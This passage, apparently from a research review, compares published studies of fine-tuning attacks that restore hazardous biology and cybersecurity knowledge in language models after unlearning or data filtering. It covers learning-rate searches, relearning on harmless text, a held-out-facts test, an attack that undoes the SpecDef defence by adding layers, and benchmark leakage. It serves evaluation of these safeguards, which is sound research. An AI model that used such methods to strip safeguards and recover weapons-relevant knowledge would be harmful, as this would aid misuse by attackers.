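| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% after 510 steps | 63.1% after 46 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 61.8% after 66 steps |
| Strong filter | 40.8% | 47.6% after 510 steps | 61.8% after 126 steps |

At the highest rate, all ten protected models passed 60%. TAR took 66 steps, or about 400 questions, and none of the other nine, which relied on unlearning or related methods, lasted longer. At the lowest rate, TAR had gained less than two percentage points after three full passes. When Rosati and colleagues raised the rate fivefold, TAR reached 60.9% after 126 steps. An evaluator who tried only the lowest rate would have concluded that TAR could withstand the entire corpus.

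The filtered model passed 60% after Rosati and colleagues trained it on about 756 questions, less than one pass through their training set, although it had held up when O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 150 million tokens of scientific papers. The choice of data may explain part of the difference, because Rosati and colleagues used questions from the benchmark itself, and some of these give away their answers. O'Brien and colleagues had set aside 405 such questions. Before any attack, the strongly filtered model got 49.1% of these right and 34.7% of the rest. If fine-tuning had only taught it to answer all 405 correctly, its overall score would have risen to about 55%.

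Giveaways could therefore explain much of the increase, but probably not all of it. The stopping rule may have added a little, because a run that ends as soon as the score passes 60% is more likely to end on a score that is high by chance. With 255 questions, a score can easily be off by three points. The rest could be biology the model learned from the questions, or knowledge the filter missed.

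The attacker can also change the model itself. Rosati and colleagues designed SpecDef, a defence that rescales parts of the weights without changing the model's outputs, so that ordinary fine-tuning ruins the model. It withstood fine-tuning at every learning rate in their comparison. They then proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it by adding layers to the model, and that the resources this takes grow in proportion to the model's size. In one experiment, an attack that had failed reached 61% after 30 steps with the same attack data once they had added three layers.

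The size of the corpus is only part of an attacker's effort. Readers also need to know which learning rates and training methods the evaluator tried, and how many runs the reported result was chosen from. In a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, defenders report resistance to far more steps than outside testers find. Differences in how thoroughly each group searches may help explain this gap, since outside testers have more reason to keep looking for settings that work.

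The figure of 10,000 steps that the filtered models withstood also comes from the people who built the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues say they made their attacks as strong as they could, but they report the main attack at only one learning rate, $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Rosati and colleagues tested the strongly filtered model at one rate below this and one above, and the model passed 60% only at the higher rate. The two studies used different attack data, so we can't tell from them whether a higher rate would also have made the scientific papers more effective.

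## Can harmless text undo a safeguard?

Fine-tuning on text that contains none of the blocked knowledge can bring that knowledge back, sometimes within a few dozen steps. The model could not have learned it from that text, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, hidden by the safeguard. The test is also easy to run, because the evaluator needs no specialist corpus and handles nothing hazardous. An attacker doesn't need such material either, and O'Brien and colleagues call this an exceptionally low-cost attack.

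The argument works only if the text contains neither the answers nor clues to them. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) summarises results from Siddiqui and colleagues, who built this condition into their definition of tamper resistance. They require that the unlearned model do no better on the forgotten material than a model retrained without the forget set, after both receive the same fine-tuning. In their tests on vision models, fine-tuning on the retain set alone restored the forgotten material under most of the unlearning methods they tried, but did not teach it to the retrained model.

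### Ten excerpts of general biology

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration on language models in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They tested three safeguarded versions of Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions before the safeguards were added. One version used RMU, and another used NPO with an added term to protect retain-set answers. The third, included for comparison, was trained to refuse using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. They fine-tuned each version with LoRA on 5 to 1,000 samples, for three epochs with one sample per step.

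| Safeguard | Before fine-tuning | Five forget-set samples | Ten retain-set samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| DPO refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

For the RMU model, the ten retain-set samples were excerpts from WMDP's general-biology corpus, at most about 10,000 tokens in total. After 30 training steps, the model answered roughly 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly. As in the attack by Che and colleagues, this was too little text to have taught the model that many answers. The models lost less than two percentage points on MMLU. Training on a thousand retain-set samples restored all three models completely.

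Later authors have sometimes misreported the RMU result. Feng and colleagues attribute the 62.4% to five samples from the retain set, but Łucki and colleagues got it with five samples from the forget set. The figure for ten samples of harmless text is 61.6%. The difference is less than a point, but only the 61.6% supports the argument about harmless text.

These are multiple-choice scores, and the recovery may not extend to written answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but could not get it to complete sentences on the forgotten subject.

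### Text about the subject without the answers

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned unlearned models on text that is related to the blocked knowledge but leaves out the answers. To make this text, they picked 15 WMDP questions, looked for public articles on the subjects those questions mention, and had GPT-4 write general background on those subjects. A language model then checked the text and removed anything that answered a question. After fine-tuning, they asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10.

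A model unlearned with gradient ascent averaged 1.27 before this fine-tuning and 6.2 after it. Another experiment used LoRA for the unlearning, on a Zephyr-7B model that originally averaged 5.92. Unlearning with NPO lowered that average to 1, and fine-tuning raised it to 5.08.

The grades probably overstate how much knowledge came back. In the published examples, the unlearned models often produce strings of broken words. Because the grader rewarded relevance, a model could gain several points just by writing fluent sentences on the subject again. Fluency matters much less in a multiple-choice test, where the related text raised the score of a model unlearned with gradient ascent from 24.67%, no better than guessing, to 47.79%.

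Their experiment with a *Harry Potter* novel has no such problem. They trained a Llama 2 model to memorise an excerpt, unlearned the excerpt with gradient ascent, and then fine-tuned the model on general facts GPT-4 had written about the three main characters. Given the first half of an 80-word passage, the model reproduced clearly more of the second half than it had before the fine-tuning. The novel's wording can't be worked out from facts about its characters, so it must have survived the unlearning.

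### Wikipedia articles

O'Brien and colleagues ran the test on their own models with Wikitext, using the same settings as in their main attack. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change.

The filtered models had the same design and received the same fine-tuning as the circuit-broken models, so their results show that Wikitext teaches a model nothing useful for these questions. The circuit-broken models must therefore have recovered knowledge they already had. Text on the subject probably weakens a safeguard as effectively as general text does, which would explain why mixing Wikitext into the main attack did not help.

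### Why does it work?

Perhaps the safeguard leaves the underlying knowledge intact and is so fragile that almost any training weakens it. There is direct evidence of this fragility for RMU. Łucki and colleagues calculated the average difference between the activations of the RMU model and those of the original model on hazardous questions. When they removed the component in the direction of that difference from the RMU model's activations as it ran, the model's score returned to 64.7% without any fine-tuning. Deleting 0.9% of the weights, chosen for their role in the unlearning, brought the score back to 54.0%.

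In Hu and colleagues' test, not just any training was enough to restore unlearned knowledge. Unlike biology text, gibberish left the score of their gradient-ascent model almost unchanged, at 25.05%. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports the opposite for another benchmark. With equal numbers of training steps, the filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much *Harry Potter* trivia as passages about Harry Potter did. Earlier researchers had found that closely related text restored the most, but their related datasets were also larger and so gave the model more updates.

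Neither result is conclusive. The second analysis kept the best score from any step, which favours scores that are high by chance. It also measured how many words an answer shared with the original model's answer, and that number can rise even if the answer doesn't contain the right fact. Hu and colleagues made a single pass through their text, so the number of updates depended on its length.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* proposes that sentence form matters more than subject in recovering unlearned facts. The researchers used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a model unlearn ten of the authors, then tried to recover those authors' names through further training. Training on other questions about the same ten authors helped little, and it did not help at all when the unlearning had run for 50 steps of gradient ascent. Training on questions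 that asked for different authors' names in the same wording restored the missing names after a few updates. Unlearning may have suppressed a way of answering along with the facts, in which case any text with the same wording would restore it.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) suggests a broader version of this idea, that unlearning also damages harmless concepts the hazardous facts depend on, and retraining repairs them. When Sondej and Yang unlearned "The capital of France is Paris", the model also unlearned that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Unlearning hazardous biology would damage ordinary biology in the same way, and an attacker's harmless text contains plenty of ordinary biology.

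They support this with 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack on other facts from the same category. The attacks undid only the forgetting that took place after the model's loss on retain text had risen by 0.1%. With the older methods they tried, forgetting before that point never exceeded one percentage point. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so the pattern needs checking on new runs. The pattern also doesn't prove that damage is the cause, since a longer unlearning run changes many things at once.

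*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence of the damage itself, from models made to forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster. After one method, a form of gradient ascent with a retain term, accuracy on similarly worded questions about unrelated subjects fell from 36% to 6%. Several models could no longer answer a spelling question about the word "Challenger".

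A less damning explanation is that the harmless text contains hints. Retain sets often deliberately cover related subjects, and the one Peleg and colleagues built includes other facts about the Challenger shuttle. Hints can also be statistical. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors also rose, although the authors are unrelated and it had not been trained on anything about those others.

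Hints are very unlikely to explain the RMU result, where ten excerpts restored about 400 answers, or the circuit-broken models that recovered after training on Wikitext. They are a more plausible explanation in tests on TOFU, or wherever the retain set is very close to the forget set.

Harmless text can also cue a model to recall what it was made to forget. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", and then made it forget them. When they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", it began to produce "Mark" again, a name that was nowhere in the new text. Recovery depended on how often the pair had appeared in the original training. With seven repetitions, the model recovered the pair every time after 17 steps. With three repetitions it did so 23% of the time, and with one it never did. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability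 of each word but may leave the associations between words in place.

### Telling the explanations apart

A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. An evaluator would fine-tune an unlearned model, and a control model never exposed to the forbidden knowledge, on several texts, such as gibberish, encyclopaedia articles and a neighbouring subject, using the same number of steps and the same format. If the control gains as much forbidden knowledge as the unlearned model, the text contains hints. If only the unlearned model gains, and every text works about equally well, the safeguard was superficial. If fine-tuning instead repairs concepts that unlearning damaged, performance on harmless neighbouring questions should drop during unlearning and then recover together with the forbidden knowledge. This recovery should occur only with texts that use those concepts.

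Whether harmless text can undo a safeguard may depend on the unlearning method. RMU works on a model's activations, while gradient ascent works on its outputs, so the two may fail in different ways. It may also depend on how the model got its knowledge. In the TOFU and *Harry Potter* experiments, researchers added the knowledge by fine-tuning shortly before they removed it, whereas models pick up hazardous biology knowledge during pretraining. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how related but harmless text could push an unlearned model back towards its old answers, but it covers only knowledge from fine-tuning.

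To judge the safeguard, the evaluator mainly needs to rule out hints in the text. A thin layer and damaged concepts are different faults, but both leave the knowledge in the weights, where anyone can recover it with harmless text.

### When a safeguard survives

Some newer unlearning methods do better on this test, but a safeguard can pass simply because harmless text never reaches the weights that matter. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, explain this with the gradient of a single layer. If the layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $y$, then for a loss $L$

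$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,x_j$$

Fine-tuning therefore moves the weight $W_{ij}$ only if the training text activates the input $x_j$. If hazardous text activates that input strongly and harmless text hardly does, a change to the weight will survive any amount of harmless fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on text on the hazardous subject can undo the change, because that text activates the input. In practice the separation is incomplete, because nearly every weight helps process both kinds of text.

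Chen and colleagues built an unlearning method on this principle. It deletes weights that matter mostly for the forget set. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it cut the WMDP cybersecurity score from 58.3% to 42.9%, and the score was 41.7% after fine-tuning on retain text. The same fine-tuning raised the score of an RMU version of the model from 47.9% back up to 55.2%. However, the new method also lowered the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8% before any attack.

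Their TOFU results show that fine-tuning only on retain text can leave nearly all of an unlearned model's remaining knowledge undetected. They measured how much of each forgotten answer a model could complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned with RMU rose from 0.054 to only 0.123 after fine-tuning on retain text, but reached 0.755 after fine-tuning on a mixture of forget and retain text. A model retrained without the forget set reached only 0.082 after fine-tuning on the same mixture, so most of what the RMU model regained was knowledge that unlearning had not removed.

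Evaluators can also miss a recovery, and so overestimate the safeguard, if they test the model only at the end of a long fine-tuning run. In one of Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiments, the attack succeeded less often once fine-tuning went beyond 40 steps, because the model began to imitate the new text.

Passing a test that uses harmless text shows resistance only to attackers who have no text on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models passed the Wikitext test, which is good evidence that they contained little hidden knowledge. But their scores still rose when evaluators fine-tuned them on papers about the subject or on benchmark questions.

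## Does fine-tuning recover old knowledge or teach new facts?

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored higher after fine-tuning on biology papers. A gain like this after an attack has three possible causes. Fine-tuning may have brought back hidden knowledge, the model may have learned the answers from the corpus, or it may have become better at taking the test, for example by learning what correct multiple-choice answers tend to look like.

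If fine-tuning recovered hidden knowledge, the unlearning failed to remove it from the weights, and the attacker also gains facts that were not in the attack corpus. If the corpus taught the model the answers, the unlearning may have worked perfectly, since a model that had never seen the forget set would have learned them too. Someone judging the risk of misuse may still care, because the attacker ends up with a model that can answer the questions. But the attacker already had the text and could have trained another open-weight model on it, so the released model adds to the risk only if it learns the material faster or uses it better. If the score rose only because the model got better at multiple-choice tests, the rise is not evidence about either the unlearning or the risk.

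Published tests do not always separate these causes. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, fine-tunes unlearned models on the forget set itself and treats the gain as recovered knowledge. But the forget set contains the answers, so some of the gain may be new learning. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned on 60 samples from the WMDP biology forget set. Their NPO model rose from 26% to 63% on the benchmark, and the model with their added defence, BECON, ended at 36%. Sixty samples could hardly teach the NPO model several hundred answers, so most of its gain was probably old knowledge. The 36% is harder to interpret, because a gain of a few points could come from any of the three causes.

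### The held-out-facts test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test in which the attack data cannot contain the answers. They start from a definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, treated as a random variable, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has fully removed the answer if and only if

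$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had said so, the weights after successful unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. The definition applies only to facts that a model cannot work out from general knowledge.

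Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a fine-tuning attack.

1. The evaluator collects facts that the model knows and that are independent of one another. Someone who knew all but one of them should be no better at guessing the last.
2. The evaluator splits the facts at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$.
3. The defender unlearns both sets.
4. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on $T$ only.
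5. The evaluator scores the model on $V$.

Since $T$ holds no information about $V$, any knowledge of $V$ that the model now shows must have been in its weights. Training on $T$ can reveal it because the defender suppressed both sets in the same way, and undoing the suppression for one tends to undo it for the other. A good unlearning method keeps the score on $V$ low even under the best attack:

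$$U^* = \arg\min_U \max_{\text{Attack}} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\left(\text{Attack}_T\left(U_{T \cup V}(\theta)\right)\right)\right]$$

Deeb and Roger applied the test to Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, questions from WMDP, and invented birthdays. Each experiment used 628 facts for $T$ and 157 for $V$. Many WMDP questions share a template or depend on the same piece of information, which made the dataset unsuitable without filtering. They removed such questions with a deliberately aggressive similarity filter, which left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions.

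They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. To compare the results, they defined

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

The original model gets the same fine-tuning, so practice with the question format should raise both numbers. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, among models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained subjects. On the event dates, even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained subjects to 25%, training on $T$ still brought back much of the forgotten material.

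The ratio of recovered to original accuracy makes recovery look somewhat more complete than it is, because both scores include correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 65% on four-option questions and the unlearned model recovers to 57%. The recovery rate is 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both scores lowers the rate to 80%, which is still enough to show that most of the knowledge had survived.

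### Does the test work?

The test could fail if $T$ contains hints about $V$, or if training on $T$ cannot reveal knowledge the model still has. Deeb and Roger used the invented birthdays to check for both problems.

To check whether $T$ contained hints about $V$, they took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on $T$. Its best score on $V$ was 31.2%, only a little above guessing. They also tested whether the attack could find knowledge they knew was hidden in a model. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and unlearned the birthdays by training only the second half. The frozen layers must still have held the birthdays, but accuracy fell to 35%. Training on $T$ brought it back to 83%.

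A low score on $V$ is weaker evidence than a high one, because an unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, and training on $T$ might then not recover any of the facts in $V$. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't measure whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

The main results for the birthdays differed from the others. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%, which is about what guessing would give if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. The difference may come from how the model learned the facts. Deeb and Roger had added the birthdays by fine-tuning, and they suspect that changes made this way are superficial and easy to reverse. They warn that a test on newly added facts can overstate how well an unlearning method would work on knowledge from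 pretraining. The same concern applies to every result on TOFU, because models also have to learn about its fictional writers by fine-tuning.

The birthday result also depended on whether the data contained duplicate names. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and training on $T$ seemed to recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for the two methods.

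### A current use of the test

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, from May 2026, uses the held-out-facts test and offers an explanation of why training on some facts brings back others. The researchers divided a model's activations into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few directions account for most of the variation, and many different texts share them. Unlearning mainly changes the activations along these shared directions. In a simplified mathematical model, the fraction of the change along direction $k$ that an attacker reverses in $s$ steps is about

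$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,s}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a positive constant. The shared directions have high variance and so recover within a few steps. Because the facts in $V$ depend on them too, those facts return as well. The proposed method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), leaves the dominant directions out when it calculates the unlearning loss, so that most of the change happens in directions that recover slowly.

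Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 57.6% on WMDP cybersecurity questions. RMU lowered the score to 28.7%, and fine-tuning on $T$ raised it to 54.6%. Another test combined MCU with two techniques from Sondej and Yang: MLP Breaking, which works much like circuit breaking, and CIR, which filters the weight updates during unlearning. The resulting model scored 25.9% before the attack and 31.6% after.

The size of the rise depends on where each model starts, so it can be misleading for ranking methods. RMU with CIR and MCU rose 11.6 points, from 31.7% to 43.3%, while MLP Breaking with CIR rose 17 points, from 20.2% to 37.2%. The first looks more robust by this measure, but it leaves the attacker with a model that answers more questions correctly. Guessing would be expected to score 25%, so almost five points of the second rise require no knowledge. A score well below chance is also not a sign of complete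 removal by Deeb and Roger's definition, because a model that reliably avoids the right answer still holds information about it.

The researchers therefore also saved each model after every epoch of unlearning, attacked all the saved versions, and compared pairs that had nearly the same forget accuracy before the attack.

| Subject | Method | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR | 23.6% | 38.9% |
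| Cybersecurity | The same with MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology | MLP Breaking + CIR | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology | The same with MCU | 22.8% | 25.4% |

MCU did better in both subjects, but the test sets were small. The researchers used 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions and kept a fifth of each for $V$, about 41 and 29 questions. MCU's advantage in biology is equivalent to roughly one question. The score is the average probability that the model gives to the right option, so it varies less than a count of right answers, but 29 questions are still very few for comparing methods. The main results also omit the original model's score after the same fine-tuning, so readers can't calculate a recovery rate.

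### When a benchmark leaks across its own split

Splitting a benchmark into $T$ and $V$ does not make the two parts independent. Feng and colleagues found that training Phi-1.5 on questions about some of TOFU's invented authors improved its answers about others. They created 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, and trained on 100, 200 or 500 of them.

Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations in TOFU. The correlations might instead lie in the wrong options, which were not part of the original benchmark. Some of the gain could also be practice with the format, since Feng and colleagues do not report what happens after training on unrelated multiple-choice questions. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who saw the same gain in an unlearned model could mistake it for recovered knowledge. (A split can also leak when the attack corpus and the questions come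 from the same documents, which is a separate problem.)

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose an "injection budget". The evaluator would choose a measure of how much information an attack adds to the model, and allow every attack the same amount. Their own rough measure counts bits. They illustrate it with an attack in which Łucki and colleagues left the weights alone and searched for a string of 100 tokens to put in front of each question. With that string, an unlearned model got nearly 55% of the WMDP biology questions right. Specifying one of four options takes two bits, so recording that many answers to about 1,300 questions would take

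$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so a string of 100 tokens can hold

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

In principle, then, the string has room for all the answers, but it does not necessarily contain them, and Łucki and colleagues had used fewer than ten questions to find it. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used it and seven of the questions to find a string. Putting that string in front of the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string evidently carried something useful from one model to the other, although this may have been a better way of choosing among options rather than the answers themselves.

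Counting bits works less well for fine-tuning, because even a small corpus can hold far more bits than the answers require. Łucki and colleagues restored about 400 answers in their RMU model by fine-tuning it on ten excerpts of general biology, which came to at most 10,000 tokens. At 15 bits per token, the excerpts could hold up to 150,000 bits, and the answers require only 800. By this measure, the excerpts could have taught the model all of the restored answers, which is very implausible for text on general biology.

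*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure of what the model actually absorbs. It starts from the observation that accuracy and loss curves do not cleanly distinguish fine-tuning that draws out existing abilities from fine-tuning that teaches new ones. For examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, excess description length can be written as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(x_i) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_n(x_i)$$

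where $p_{i-1}$ is the model's probability after training on the examples before $x_i$, and $p_n$ is the final model's. The first sum is the number of bits needed to encode each example before the model has trained on it, and the second is the number needed once training is over. A model with hidden knowledge should start predicting new examples well after the first few, so the difference stays small. A model that has to learn every fact separately keeps being surprised until the end. The paper develops the idea with toy models. In a test of a safeguard, the measure would also count whatever the model learned about the style of the text, so it would not isolate the hazardous facts.

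### Subtracting a never-exposed control

Instead of counting bits, evaluators can compare an unlearned model's gain with that of a control that was never exposed to the knowledge. The control can learn a great deal from the attack data alone. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports tests on image classifiers that were retrained from scratch without one class of images and so scored 0% on it. After a relearning attack from earlier work, these models recognised about 66% of the missing class on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. On the larger TinyImageNet they reached about 85%, close to the 88% scored by the original model, which had trained on the class. Without this control, an evaluator would have concluded from such scores that unlearning had failed, even though these models had not learned the class before the attack.

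In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) tested a new unlearning method of the same name on the TOFU benchmark rather than WMDP. The method lowers the probability of the most informative words in a text, such as names and dates, and leaves the model's predictions for the other words unchanged. They took models that had unlearned 400 of TOFU's questions and fine-tuned them on 40 of those questions for 200 steps. The control was a model trained only on TOFU's other 3,600 questions. The researchers scored each model by the average probability it gave to the true answer.

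| Model | Gain after the attack | Gain minus the control's |
|---|---|---|
| Never-exposed control | 0.05 | 0 |
| SHRED | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The 40 examples alone account for about a third of SHRED's gain, but only a small part of the gains for NPO and RMU. Those two models therefore probably regained mostly knowledge that unlearning had left in place. SHRED appears to have left some as well, though much less.

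The subtraction is accurate only if an unlearned model learns from the 40 examples as fast as the control does. If unlearning makes a model learn faster or slower, the remainder is off by the difference. Hu, Rostami and colleagues do not say whether the score includes the 40 training questions. If it covers all 400, a model could gain up to 0.10 by memorising those 40. That could account for much of SHRED's gain, but not for the gains of NPO and RMU.

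The starting scores are also inconsistent. According to the text, NPO and RMU scored near zero before the attack, but their scores in the paper's main results are 0.294 for NPO and 0.823 for RMU. A model that starts at 0.823 can't gain 0.67 on a scale that ends at 1, so the attack on RMU must have used a different version of the model.

A small gain can also mean that unlearning has broken the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), relearning attacks on Llama-3.1-8B raised the accuracy of an RMU model on WMDP by 27 percentage points, while some other models recovered little because their general behaviour had collapsed. Such a collapse does not explain SHRED's result, since its general score on TOFU was as high as the original model's. But the result covers only facts that researchers had added by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that unlearning can look more robust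 than it is when tested on such facts. Hu, Rostami and colleagues treat WMDP as outside SHRED's intended scope, and SHRED lowered the cybersecurity score on that benchmark by only three to five points.

### Learning the test

Many WMDP questions can be answered from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues used three language models to find such questions, and each model picked the right option between 50% and 55% of the time without seeing the question. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 biology questions, compared with about 20 expected if each had guessed at random.

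A model's ability to use such shortcuts still depends partly on its familiarity with biology. On the 405 questions, the unfiltered model scored 73.3% and the strongly filtered one 49.1%, a gap of 24 points. On the other 868 questions, the gap was less than nine points. A model that has read a lot of biology is probably better at telling which option sounds right, even if it does not know the fact. A fine-tuning corpus can supply that general familiarity, so gains on the full benchmark may overstate the model's specialist knowledge.

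O'Brien and colleagues hoped to strengthen their filtered models by teaching them false biology, so they had a language model rewrite the WMDP forget corpus with errors. One version contained subtle changes, and the other changed the text radically and added many references to school-level cell biology. Unexpectedly, training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models use shortcuts in the questions. Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting.

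Training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions had raised these models' scores by only about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format was not their main problem. A model with less previous training on such questions might gain more.

How evaluators score answers can matter more than this. The unlearned models that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned recovered more fully when scored by letter than by the probability of the answer text. Under the prompt attack, the model similarly reached 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when it had to write out its answers. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar when they attacked their filtered models by altering activations instead of weights. The attack, which they had tuned on 32 separate questions, was surprisingly effective in the multiple-choice format but failed under cloze scoring. They suggest that it had found general tricks for answering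 multiple-choice questions.

A low score for the answer text does not prove that the knowledge is gone, though. NPO makes particular wording improbable, so a model may still pick the right answer from a list while giving its text a low probability. This could explain why Feng and colleagues found the widest gap between the two scores for NPO. They recommend that evaluators report results in several formats, because a model that can still produce the information in any one of them has not unlearned it.

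## What if the attack data and the test questions share sources?

A fine-tuned model can also score higher because the attack corpus includes the documents that experts used to write the test questions. This can easily happen with WMDP, since the benchmark supplies both questions and corpora, and researchers routinely use them together. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, for example, takes its forget set from the WMDP corpora and scores the unlearned models on the WMDP questions. If someone attacks such a model with the same corpora, the result depends partly on what share of the questions the corpora answer. That share probably differs greatly between biology and cybersecurity.

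### Where the questions and corpora come from

Li and colleagues began with threat models, which describe the stages of a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Experts wrote questions for those stages, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

The papers in both biology corpora come from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The forget corpus includes papers that the questions are based on. For the retain corpus, Li and colleagues sampled papers from across general biology, but left out everything in the forget corpus and used keywords to exclude hazardous topics.

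The forget corpus has 24,453 papers and there are 1,273 questions, so even if each question came from a different paper, the source papers would make up only about 5% of the corpus. Five papers drawn at random would include a source paper less than a quarter of the time, so shared sources can't explain why five forget-set samples restored more than 400 answers in Łucki and colleagues' RMU model. The main attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used far more data, roughly 150 million distinct tokens. That is about 6,000 tokens for each paper in the corpus, so the attack probably covered most of the corpus, including the source papers.

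In cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for keywords related to the test's topics and used a language model to select the most relevant passages. This implies that they chose the passages to suit the questions. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, instead describe the cybersecurity questions as based on passages from GitHub.

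Many of the cybersecurity questions probably have no source in the corpus. In an early version of the benchmark, 1,090 of the 2,225 questions were in categories that require the model to interpret code or network traffic. A corpus can teach this skill, but it is unlikely to contain the answer for a particular piece of code.

In Li and colleagues' own fine-tuning test, an unlearned Mistral-7B regained its cybersecurity performance. How to interpret this result depends on the overlap between the attack data and the test questions, but an early version of their paper gives conflicting accounts of which data they used. It is the retain corpus in the main description and the forget corpus in the figure caption. The retain corpus came from searches for subjects such as databases and operating systems, so it could hardly have taught the model the answers. If Li and colleagues used the forget corpus,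 the interpretation depends on how many of the answers that corpus contains.

### How many questions does the corpus answer?

After their unlearning method, SHRED, had little effect on the cybersecurity test, Hu, Rostami and colleagues checked whether the forget corpus covered the test's questions. They took the correct answer to each question, discarded common words and any word shorter than seven characters, and searched the corpus for the rest. They counted a question as covered if at least one of the remaining words appeared in the corpus. They also ran the search with words from the questions.

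| Subject | Questions | Word from the question in the corpus | Word from the answer in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 100.0% | 92.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 99.9% | 46.1% |

The figures for words from the questions are almost meaningless, because general technical vocabulary appears in any large body of text on the subject. Words from the answers are more specific, but a text can contain them without stating the fact being tested. Hu, Rostami and colleagues therefore looked more closely at the first five cybersecurity questions that had a match.

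| Subject of the question | Matching word | Where the corpus uses it | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Windows stores passwords | "special" | "Specially", in a passage on graphics memory | Coincidence |
| What a given macro does | "downloads" | Web addresses for router software | Coincidence |
| Where to place a value that guards against memory tampering | "address" | The hardware address of a network device | Coincidence |
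| How to set up one feature of a security-testing tool | The name of a command | The same command with a different option | Related pattern |
| What a given program prints | "checksum" | An error message from a debugging tool | Coincidence |

A further category was for passages that answer the question directly, and none of the five matches belonged in it. The one genuine match only shows a pattern from which a model could work out the answer.

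From this one match in five, Hu, Rostami and colleagues estimate that the corpus teaches roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity test. Their own figures give slightly less:

$$\tfrac{1}{5} \times 46.1\% \approx 9\%$$

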